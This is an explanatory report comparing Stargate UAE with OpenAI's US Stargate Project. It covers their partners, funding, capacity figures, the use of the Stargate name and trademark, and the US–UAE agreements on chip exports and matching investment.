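# How Stargate UAE relates to the US Stargate Project

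## The American Stargate Project, Stargate UAE and the partners they share

The Stargate Project is a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in artificial intelligence (AI) data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced it on 21 January 2025. Stargate UAE is a cluster of AI data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI and five other companies announced it on 22 May 2025.

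The projects share a name and four corporate partners, but they have different builders, and the January plan covered only the United States. OpenAI called the Abu Dhabi cluster "the first international deployment of Stargate" in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. That could mean a foreign branch of the American company or a separate venture by some of the same firms, with different owners and funding.

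### What the companies announced in January 2025

The American project began with a White House event. Gerut (2025), in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project*, reported that evening that Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle had stood with President Trump.

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), which SoftBank co-signed, describes the Stargate Project as a new company that intends to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with Masayoshi Son as chairman. The initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an AI investment fund from Abu Dhabi. MGX's role in the American project was announced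 four months before Stargate UAE.

The project also had "key initial technology partners": OpenAI and Oracle again, the chip designer Arm, Microsoft, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Microsoft was not among the named investors, but it was already OpenAI's main supplier of computing power and had held exclusive rights to provide new capacity. On the day of the launch, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had exchanged this exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which gives it the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wants. It had also approved OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, mainly for research and for training models. These changes allowed OpenAI to seek new capacity through Stargate.

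The announcement defined the partners' roles more firmly than the funding. The new company "intends" to invest the $500 billion, none of the four funders disclosed its share, and OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that they were still finalising definitive agreements. Construction had already started in Abilene, Texas, at what became the flagship site.

### What the companies announced in May 2025

The Abu Dhabi project became public in two steps. The first came on 15 May 2025, during a visit by Trump, when the American and Emirati governments unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt (GW) development on ten square miles in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, was to build the campus and operate it with American firms. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) also records the ground-breaking for a first data centre of 1 GW, but does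 not mention OpenAI or the name Stargate.

A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco announced that they would build a 1 GW cluster on the campus and call it Stargate UAE. Given the short gap, the partners had probably settled most of the arrangement before Trump landed. Still, both governments had presented the campus, its builder and its first gigawatt without mentioning Stargate.

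According to the partners' joint release, posted on SoftBank's website as *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, then its newest. Cisco supplies networking and "zero-trust" security, in which the network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts (MW) to go live in 2026.

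SoftBank has no defined task in Stargate UAE, unlike Cisco and Nvidia, which the release names alongside it. Son's statement adds only that SoftBank is "proud to support the UAE's leap forward". This is odd, since SoftBank chairs the American project and is responsible for its finances. In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) also announced that it would develop data centre sites with SoftBank in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

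One plausible reason is that G42 has taken the financing role that SoftBank has in the US project. IEEE ComSoc's blog post *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, which draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that G42 would pay for the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* says that G42 probably owns the chips as well. If G42 pays for both, there is little left for another financier to fund. SoftBank may still have a role that the partners have not disclosed.

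OpenAI's role also differs between the two projects. In the American project it was an investor, the operator and the customer. In Abu Dhabi it is an operator, according to the joint release of May 2025, and RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* described it in January 2026 as the data centre's future first customer. No one announced that OpenAI would own any of the data centre. The joint release doesn't list equity funders or name a chairman, and the six companies called their arrangement a partnership, whereas OpenAI and SoftBank had described the American project in January 2025 as a new company.

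According to IEEE ComSoc, the partners had finalised only the first 200 MW of the 1 GW by late May 2025, so the full figure was less settled than the ceremony suggested.

### The partners side by side

The table gives each company's role as the partners described it at the two launches.

| Partner | Stargate Project (January 2025) | Stargate UAE (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lead partner with operational responsibility; equity funder; technology partner; user of the data centres | Operator, with Oracle |
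| Oracle | Equity funder; technology partner | Operator, with OpenAI |
| SoftBank | Lead partner with financial responsibility; equity funder; Son as chairman | Partner with no stated task |
| Nvidia | Technology partner | Supplier of GB300 systems |
| MGX | Equity funder | No role |
| Microsoft | Technology partner | No role |
| Arm | Technology partner | No role |
| G42 | No role | Builder |
| Cisco | No role | Supplier of networking and security |

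Four of the nine partners are in both projects, and the most substantial overlap is OpenAI and Oracle, which do much the same work in both countries. At Abilene, OpenAI trains and runs its models on Oracle's cloud, and in Abu Dhabi the two companies are to operate the cluster. Nvidia's presence in both projects is weaker evidence of a connection, because it sells chips to nearly everyone who builds large AI data centres. SoftBank's presence in Abu Dhabi is hard to weigh because nobody knows what it does there.

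No Emirati company had a named role in both projects. MGX invested in the American company, and G42 is building Stargate UAE. But the two companies are closely related, because G42 was a founding partner of MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both.

### OpenAI for Countries

Stargate UAE was the first deal under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme of partnerships with governments outside the United States. OpenAI launched the programme on 7 May 2025, about two weeks before the Abu Dhabi announcement, and called it "a new initiative within the Stargate project" (OpenAI, 2025). The company wrote that many countries had asked for help building their own Stargates.

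OpenAI offered to help these governments build data centres in their own countries and to provide a ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture. It also proposed raising a national start-up fund with them, using local capital and some of its own. The partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI would coordinate all of this with the US government, and it initially aimed for ten projects with individual countries or regions.

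The Abu Dhabi deal follows that template closely. OpenAI described it as an investment in the 1 GW cluster paired with an Emirati investment in Stargate infrastructure in the United States. It added that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". IEEE ComSoc reported that OpenAI said an enhanced ChatGPT would be free across the country, but in its written announcement OpenAI promised only that people there would be able to access its technology. OpenAI did not mention the start-up fund in that announcement.

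The programme has since moved away from data centres. RTÉ reported that eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms. Estonia's deal put a version of ChatGPT into secondary schools, and South Korea was discussing a flood and drought warning system with OpenAI. Of the countries RTÉ described, only Norway and the UAE had agreements that involved building data centres. The same month, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the programme for OpenAI, announced new work on education, health, skills training, disaster response and cybersecurity in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026).

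Chile, which joined OpenAI for Countries in November 2026, shows how little membership can involve. Its agreement covers training for civil servants and advice for start-ups. According to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026), it is non-binding and contains no commitment to invest or buy anything. OpenAI now has more than ten partner countries, but that count is weak evidence that it has met the target it set in May 2025, when it described the partnerships as "formalized infrastructure collaborations". A country can join without having a Stargate, so membership alone does not tie Stargate UAE very closely to the American project.

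### What the gigawatt figures mean

A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts of electric power. Companies measure the size of a data centre in gigawatts because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a site can run. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* estimates that one gigawatt is enough for roughly 750,000 American homes.

The January 2025 announcement had no gigawatt figure. OpenAI supplied one six months later, in OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), where it restated the original commitment as $500 billion for 10 GW of capacity in the United States. Against that goal the Abu Dhabi project is modest:

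| | Size | Share of the 10 GW American goal |
|---|---|---|
| First part of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | 2% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 10% |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | 50% |

Stargate UAE is 1 GW of a 5 GW campus, and its first stage is 200 MW. Comparing the whole campus with the American project is a mistake, because the other 4 GW is not part of Stargate. In May 2025 Emirati leaders were still looking for other tenants to fill it.

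These numbers are still large for the UAE. The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Stargate UAE alone would use about a twentieth of national demand.

The number of chips per gigawatt is less certain. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that just over 5 GW of American capacity would run more than 2 million chips, or about 400,000 per gigawatt. IEEE ComSoc put the figure at roughly a million per gigawatt, with cooling included. OpenAI's ratio is the safer one because OpenAI is planning the sites. At that ratio, Stargate UAE would have about 400,000 chips, with 80,000 of them in the first 200 MW. Epoch AI projects that the finished cluster will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. This is consistent with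 OpenAI's ratio if each new chip has the computing power of about five H100s.

Epoch AI's projection assumes 1 GW of "IT power", which is the electricity that reaches the computers. Cooling and other equipment use additional power, so a site with 1 GW of IT power draws more than 1 GW in total. The partners did not specify in the joint release whether their own 1 GW figure is IT power or total power.

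The costs are even harder to compare. OpenAI's American commitment works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), put the cost of Stargate UAE's single gigawatt at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. These totals may not cover the same things, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that building in Abu Dhabi is cheaper.

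In April 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its 2029 goal of 10 GW. The total included all the capacity it had secured, much of it still to be built. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had contracted 3 GW of the total in the preceding 90 days. OpenAI defines the goal as capacity in the United States, so the gigawatt in Abu Dhabi does not count toward it.

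## What the name Stargate covers

OpenAI uses the name Stargate for data centres in both the United States and Abu Dhabi. How Stargate UAE relates to the US project depends on whether the name refers to a company, a programme or a brand. If Stargate is a company, its shareholders may own part of the Abu Dhabi cluster. If it is a programme, OpenAI directs the work in both places but need not own any of it. If it is a brand, the partners only need to be free to use the name.

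### From "a new company" to an "umbrella"

In January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank introduced Stargate as "a new company", a joint venture to build data centres in the United States. Four months later, OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi cluster and called Stargate its "AI infrastructure platform" and a long-term vision for building capacity "around the world". This broader description could include Stargate UAE. A joint venture for American data centres had no obvious reason to build in the Gulf, but OpenAI could extend its own platform to any country where it found partners. OpenAI did not explain the change, and in the same announcement it referred to January as the time "when we launched Stargate", as if the company and the platform were the same thing.

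In a post on 22 July 2025, OpenAI widened the description to an "overarching AI infrastructure platform". It listed data centre partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave (which rents out computing power for AI), and foreign investment in American infrastructure through OpenAI for Countries. The list does not include the joint venture, and SoftBank appears only as one of three partners. It also omits data centres outside the United States, although OpenAI had announced Stargate UAE two months earlier. That omission probably means little, because the post was about American capacity.

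SoftBank accepted the new description, even though its head, Son, was supposed to chair Stargate. In September 2025 it announced five more American sites with OpenAI and Oracle, and the version of the announcement on its own website also calls Stargate "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025).

By April 2026 OpenAI was describing Stargate to the *Financial Times* as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. On 29 April OpenAI called it a "long-term effort" and said that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), the project had become "a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans". *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji,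 2026) also uses the name for teams inside OpenAI, calling those responsible for data centre design, partnerships and operations "the Stargate groups".

However, OpenAI does not use the name for all its data-centre projects. In August 2026 it announced that it would lease about 8 GW in Pike County, Ohio, far more than at any site it had announced as Stargate, but the announcement did not use the name (OpenAI, 2026). In November it was trying out a generic label, "compute campuses", to win over people who oppose data centres near their homes (Sataua, 2026). OpenAI may be retiring the Stargate name, but two examples are not enough to be sure.

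### What became of the joint venture

Signs of trouble appeared within months. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that SoftBank's financing talks had run into difficulties amid economic uncertainty over tariffs. In June, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that the Stargate venture was "not formed yet". Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing* presents both alongside the July press reports.

In July Eliot Brown and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had completed no data centre deals in six months. People familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI and SoftBank disagreed over where to build. One point of dispute was how much to build on sites linked to SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed energy developer. The partners had promised to deploy $100 billion "immediately". Their plan for 2025 was now one small data centre, probably in Ohio, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI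 Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*.

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* attributes this to three people involved in what The Information called a "shelved idea". OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment.

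The Information also offered an explanation, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers* summarises. After the White House launch, OpenAI employees scouted American sites for campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them to OpenAI. Some considered using it purely to raise capital for chips and infrastructure. Then OpenAI found that lenders would charge it a large premium to borrow on its own, but would offer much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI therefore went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

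In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large bilateral deals. Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked* attributes this to people familiar with the matter and quotes a person involved in the construction, who called the original plan "a completely antiquated line". OpenAI executives replied that the guiding principle was still to build more computing capacity, which does not contradict the report.

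All three outlets relied mainly on unnamed sources, and the many articles that repeat their reports add no independent evidence. The accounts are still probably right, because the outlets reached compatible conclusions over nine months and Catz had spoken on the record. The public contracts also fit, because OpenAI signed them with Oracle or SoftBank's subsidiary rather than through a company the three partners owned. The reports do not establish whether the partners ever dissolved the joint venture, so it may still exist on paper.

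### The partners' reply

The companies did not accept that Stargate had stalled. In July 2025 they told the *Journal* in a joint statement that they were "moving at hyperscale and speed" and that projects were advancing in several states. Bisnow noted that Altman had called the relationship with SoftBank a "wonderful partnership" in a video appearance at a SoftBank event the week before. On 22 July OpenAI announced the 4.5 GW agreement with Oracle and said it now expected to exceed its original commitment. OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that SoftBank was not financing any of that new capacity.

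The partners gave a fuller account of Stargate on 23 September, at an event in Abilene with Senator Ted Cruz and local officials. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) quotes Cruz's "message number one", that America would beat China in the race for AI. The partners named five new sites, chosen from more than 300 proposals. Together with Abilene and projects with CoreWeave, these brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years. OpenAI (2025) wrote that this put Stargate "ahead of schedule" and on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of 2025.

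The *Journal*'s and OpenAI's counts can both be correct because they measure different things. The *Journal* counted deals by the joint venture and found none, while OpenAI counted all the capacity it had arranged under the Stargate name, whoever was paying for it.

OpenAI seems to have missed the date it set in September. The Information reported that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had not secured the 10 GW it wanted through Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI's later figures also suggest this. It added more than 3 GW of its April 2026 total in the previous 90 days, so it had only about 7 GW at the end of January unless that total was well above 10 GW. OpenAI therefore secured 10 GW a few months later than it forecast in September, but still about three years before its original deadline of 2029.

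### Abilene and the other American sites

The data centre in Abilene became a Stargate site without the joint venture. Oracle developed the site, and the data centre company Crusoe is constructing the buildings. Work began before OpenAI or SoftBank was involved, and Oracle at first expected Elon Musk's xAI to be the tenant, according to Siegler. After xAI went elsewhere, OpenAI became the customer for Oracle's cloud at the site and named it "Stargate I". This arrangement requires a developer, a cloud company and a customer, but not SoftBank's money.

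Sources disagree about whether SoftBank was involved in Abilene. According to Bisnow, the *Journal* found that SoftBank had no part in Abilene or in a second Texas data centre, in Denton, that OpenAI also called Stargate. Fortune (2026) described SoftBank as "an investment partner" in an account of the Abilene buildings. The *Journal*'s version is more convincing because its reporters were examining which projects the partnership had financed, while Fortune mentioned SoftBank in passing and may have meant the wider Stargate Project.

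Crusoe had finished two of Abilene's eight buildings by March 2026 and expected to finish the rest by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI dropped its plans to expand the site further. Microsoft is now pursuing its own AI development on the same land.

The five sites from September 2025 follow two patterns:

| Site | Developer | SoftBank's part |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, with Crusoe | None, according to *The Wall Street Journal* |
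| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | None announced |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | None announced |
| Wisconsin | Oracle, with the data centre company Vantage | None announced |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Developer |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Owner, through SB Energy |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April 2026, all with construction or other activity under way. Only Abilene was operating, at an estimated 0.6 GW. The seventh site is probably in Saline, Michigan, where the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI.

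OpenAI had hoped the Milam County site would be the first data centre it built for itself, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's negotiators travelled to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to settle the matter with Son, according to The Information. Under the compromise, SB Energy builds and operates the site and OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the power systems and the connections between chips. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal in January 2026 "as part of Stargate". It signed a lease for 1.2 GW, and OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

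OpenAI therefore owns a share of the developer, but SoftBank's subsidiary owns the data centre. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips too, with OpenAI as their user. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, which Renaissance Capital excerpts, SB Energy names OpenAI as an investor and, through an affiliate, as the customer in both Milam County and Pike County. The prospectus is firmer evidence of the roles because companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus.

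The Pike County project has nearly the same structure as the one in Milam County. SB Energy will build, own and operate the Pike County data centre, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. OpenAI announced the Milam County site as part of Stargate but did not use the name when it announced Pike County.

### Who owns the word

*The Wall Street Journal* also reported in July 2025, citing public filings, that SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, and Siegler and Bisnow repeated this. If so, OpenAI was using another company's trademark to name data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi.

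The American record is less settled. Gleanmark's *STARGATE Trademark*, which summarises data from the US Patent and Trademark Office, shows an application but no registration. SoftBank filed the application on 31 January 2025, ten days after the White House event, and claimed priority from a Japanese application of 27 January. On 14 July an examiner issued a "non-final office action", a letter that lists problems with an application and lets the applicant respond. The office suspended the application on 16 October. Gleanmark lists it as pending, and the latest entry, a procedural code, is dated 24 April 2026.

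SoftBank was therefore an applicant when the *Journal* called it the holder, and it remains one. It could still have some rights, since American law also protects names a company uses in trade without registering. But OpenAI has used the name far more than SoftBank.

The application covers AI software and cloud computing, as well as renting data centre facilities, leasing land and investing funds. Those activities match what the joint venture was supposed to do, so SoftBank probably filed to protect the name of the company it had agreed to finance.

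Gleanmark gives no reason for the suspension. American examiners often suspend an application until an earlier one for a similar mark is decided, and others besides SoftBank have sought rights to the name. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/028* (2025) lists an international registration of "Stargate" for AI software by a private applicant in France. It is dated 23 January 2025, four days before SoftBank's Japanese filing, but nothing links it to the US suspension. The film studio MGM, now part of Amazon, has much older American registrations connected with the 1994 film *Stargate*, including one for cigarette lighters. A filing on Docket Alarm shows that MGM has used them to oppose another applicant's bid to register a mark for software development.

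None of this would settle who may use the name in Abu Dhabi, because a trademark registration applies only in the country or region that grants it. It is unclear whether SoftBank, OpenAI or G42 has registered "Stargate" in the UAE. OpenAI mentioned no licence when it announced Stargate UAE, and Gleanmark shows no licence to OpenAI or G42. But companies can license a name privately, so SoftBank may well have given permission. Its claim to the name might explain why it is a partner in Stargate UAE without a stated task, but that is a guess.

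### What the name implies for Stargate UAE

Stargate is now best understood as OpenAI's brand for computing capacity it arranges with partners, and Stargate UAE is part of Stargate in that sense. There is no sign that Stargate UAE is part of the joint venture, which was meant to build only in the United States.

The Stargate name does not reliably show who owns a site or whether SoftBank is involved. Oracle and Crusoe are behind the site in Abilene, SoftBank's subsidiary owns the one in Milam County, and G42 is building the one in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI uses the name in Abilene, where SoftBank apparently has no stake, but did not use it in Pike County, where SoftBank's subsidiary will own the data centre.

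The name Stargate doesn't show who owns the buildings or the chips in Abu Dhabi. Neither does SoftBank's trademark application, since a company can own a brand without owning the data centres that carry it. Any proof that SoftBank, OpenAI or MGX has a share in Stargate UAE would have to come from contracts, company registers or the export licences for the chips.

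## How government agreements, investments and export licences connect the two projects

Unlike the American sites, Stargate UAE needs US government permission to receive Nvidia's advanced systems. Since 2023 the US has restricted such exports to the Gulf for fear that the technology could reach China. In May 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let far more chips into the UAE, and the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. This agreement links the Abu Dhabi cluster to data centres in the United States, though not necessarily to OpenAI's.

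### The bargain of May 2025

The two governments signed the agreement, which they call the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. It has four parts:

1. The United States lets advanced AI chips go to the UAE.
2. American companies run the data centres on the campus and sell cloud services from them. The US Department of Commerce described the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).
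3. The UAE invests in data centres in the United States.
4. The UAE brings its security rules closer to American ones, so that the chips do not end up with unapproved users.

The four-paragraph official summary, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, covers the first 1 GW data centre, the 5 GW campus, easier entry for Emirati investment funds into the United States, and a working group that the governments would set up within 30 days. It gives no number of chips, sum of money or deadline for the investments. Those details come only from the parties' separate descriptions and from unnamed officials, and these accounts conflict.

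### What the UAE promised to match

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* gives the most specific official account of the UAE's commitment "to invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". A week later, OpenAI gave a narrower account, which paired the 1 GW cluster with "UAE investment into U.S. Stargate infrastructure".

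The White House version does not require any money to go to Stargate. The UAE could meet its terms by financing data centres for Google, xAI or anyone else. The joint release that SoftBank posted falls between the two versions. It says Emirati entities would expand their investments in American digital infrastructure "in projects such as Stargate U.S.", so it names Stargate as an example but does not require investment in it.

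The Emirati government's wording is closer to the White House's than to OpenAI's. Six days after OpenAI's announcement, Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, listed the same "dual investments" in the same order, but wrote "digital infrastructure in the U.S." where OpenAI had written "U.S. Stargate infrastructure". He may not have meant anything by the change. Still, the American and Emirati governments made the promise, and neither said the money had to go to Stargate.

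The table follows the White House version and adds what the matching capacity would cost at $50 billion per gigawatt, the figure implied by OpenAI's original American commitment.

| Built in Abu Dhabi | Minimum match in the United States | Approximate cost of the match |
|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 200 MW | $10 billion |
| All of Stargate UAE (1 GW) | 1 GW | $50 billion |
| The full campus (5 GW) | 5 GW | $250 billion |

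The UAE would not have to pay for all of this itself. The phrase "invest in, build, or finance" could cover a minority stake in a data centre, and the White House did not specify how large a share would count or set a deadline for the American capacity.

News reports described a match in dollars instead. *The New York Times*, quoted in ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*, reported that G42 and its partners would invest a dollar in American data centres for every dollar they invested in the Emirates, and that G42 was expected to help pay for OpenAI's American data centres. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* also described a dollar-for-dollar contribution to the American Stargate. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported a third formula, in which the UAE matches the value of the chips it receives. NDTV's *Trump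 Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025) carries that report in full.

These formulas give different results. If Stargate UAE costs $30 billion, as Reuters reported, an equal investment in the US would buy only about 0.6 GW at OpenAI's US price per gigawatt. A matching investment based only on the cost of the chips would be smaller still, because it would exclude the buildings and power supply.

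More than a year later, the US government still described the promise in general terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues export licences, wrote in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments in U.S. AI digital infrastructure buildout", but did not define "matching" or mention Stargate.

### MGX and the trail of Emirati money

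MGX is the most obvious route for investment from Abu Dhabi into the American Stargate sites, because it was an initial funder of the Stargate Project. Abu Dhabi created MGX in March 2024 with G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. G42's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* does not state how much of MGX each of them owns. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that MGX would start with new capital from Abu Dhabi's government, according to a version of the story in The Edge Malaysia.

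It is clearer who controls MGX than who owns it. Sheikh Tahnoon is its chairman, and his vice-chairman is Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, were on MGX's board at the time of its second meeting, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX second board meeting*. Al Mubarak also has a government role, and in May 2025 he and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were the two officials responsible for starting a wider economic framework between their countries. Some of the people who direct MGX therefore also run G42 or negotiate for the UAE, so an investment by MGX in Stargate would be close to an investment by the Emirati state.

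MGX has turned to outside investors for a fund of nearly $50 billion, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Some of the money MGX now spends therefore belongs to others, and neither government has explained whether it counts towards the match.

MGX never disclosed how much it committed to the Stargate joint venture. Because the venture reportedly stalled, MGX may have paid little or nothing into it.

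MGX's investment in OpenAI is better documented. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company. That total covers all investors, and MGX's share is not public. OpenAI could have spent some of the money on rent at Abilene or another Stargate site, but companies pool their cash, so outsiders cannot trace it to a particular building. MGX has also invested in OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and xAI, so its OpenAI stake looks more like part of a broad bet on AI companies than a payment under the Stargate UAE deal.

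Other Emirati investments in American data centres did not go through Stargate. MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed a further $5 billion to expand it. MGX had also formed an AI infrastructure partnership with Microsoft and the investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners in 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. The Dubai developer DAMAC plans to spend $20 billion on up to 2 GW of American data centres, according to UAE Preferred, a site that promotes Emirati investment in the United States. At its full 2 GW, DAMAC's plan would be twice the size of Stargate UAE. It is unclear whether the governments count it, or whether investments planned before May 2025 qualify.

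In June 2026 Al Mubarak and Lutnick reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE well ahead of its first-year targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy wrote that AI projects, led mostly by MGX and G42, "span various US states". It named an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma but no American data centre.

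None of these announcements or reports connects a sum of Emirati money to a named American Stargate site. Some Emirati money may have reached the sites indirectly, through OpenAI or the companies that build and own them.

### From 500,000 chips a year to licence-free access

Under the preliminary terms that reporters described in May 2025, the United States would allow up to 500,000 advanced chips a year into the UAE, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government published these numbers. At OpenAI's ratio of about 400,000 chips per gigawatt, the American companies' share for one year would be enough to fill Stargate UAE, while G42's 100,000 chips would fill about 250 MW.

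The first licences took almost five months. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with facilities in the UAE, but none for G42. Bloomberg named only Oracle as a customer. A US official told Bloomberg that the licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans for a reciprocal investment in the United States, but would not give the value of the licences or the investment. The timing of later licences would depend partly on how those plans developed.

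This is the best evidence that chip exports to Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in the US were linked in practice as well as in speeches. It doesn't show that the money went to Stargate. Bloomberg also didn't report that Oracle's chips were for Stargate UAE, though that seems likely because Oracle is one of the cluster's two operators. If so, Oracle may own some of the chips there, whereas Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns them.

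On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The bureau would monitor compliance. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the number modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips it estimated a gigawatt needs. G42's 35,000 chips would fill 70 MW by that estimate and nearly 90 MW by OpenAI's ratio, both less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

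Deliveries followed in 2026. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived by May, with more on the way.

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced much of this case-by-case licensing. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, connected the change to the UAE's growing part in Washington's strategy towards Iran. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lists who can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence:

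- the UAE's government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, objected to press coverage that suggested otherwise, since the US government must approve each recipient by name. Some users and uses also remain forbidden. MGX is not on the list, but the bureau wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the fund.

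This is a large change for Stargate UAE, because its builder and both of its operators are on the list. G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027, and if the two companies have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not explain what becoming a US company involves. Mattone (2026) wrote in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 has to become American within nine months, but this overstates the requirement because the companies can apply instead.

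The rule sets no yearly limit on chips for the approved companies and does not make their access depend on Emirati investment. In October 2025 Washington could withhold licences until it saw investment plans, but it has now given up much of that leverage, at least over chips for OpenAI and Oracle. It could still use G42's 2027 deadline to press for the American data centres, or remove companies from the list, but the matching promise depends more on goodwill than it did before.

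### Objections and replies

Bloomberg reported that some Trump administration officials thought the United States got too little in return, particularly on China, for raising the number of chips allowed each year from about 100,000 in an earlier plan to 500,000. They also thought the May agreement did not set out security conditions in enough detail.

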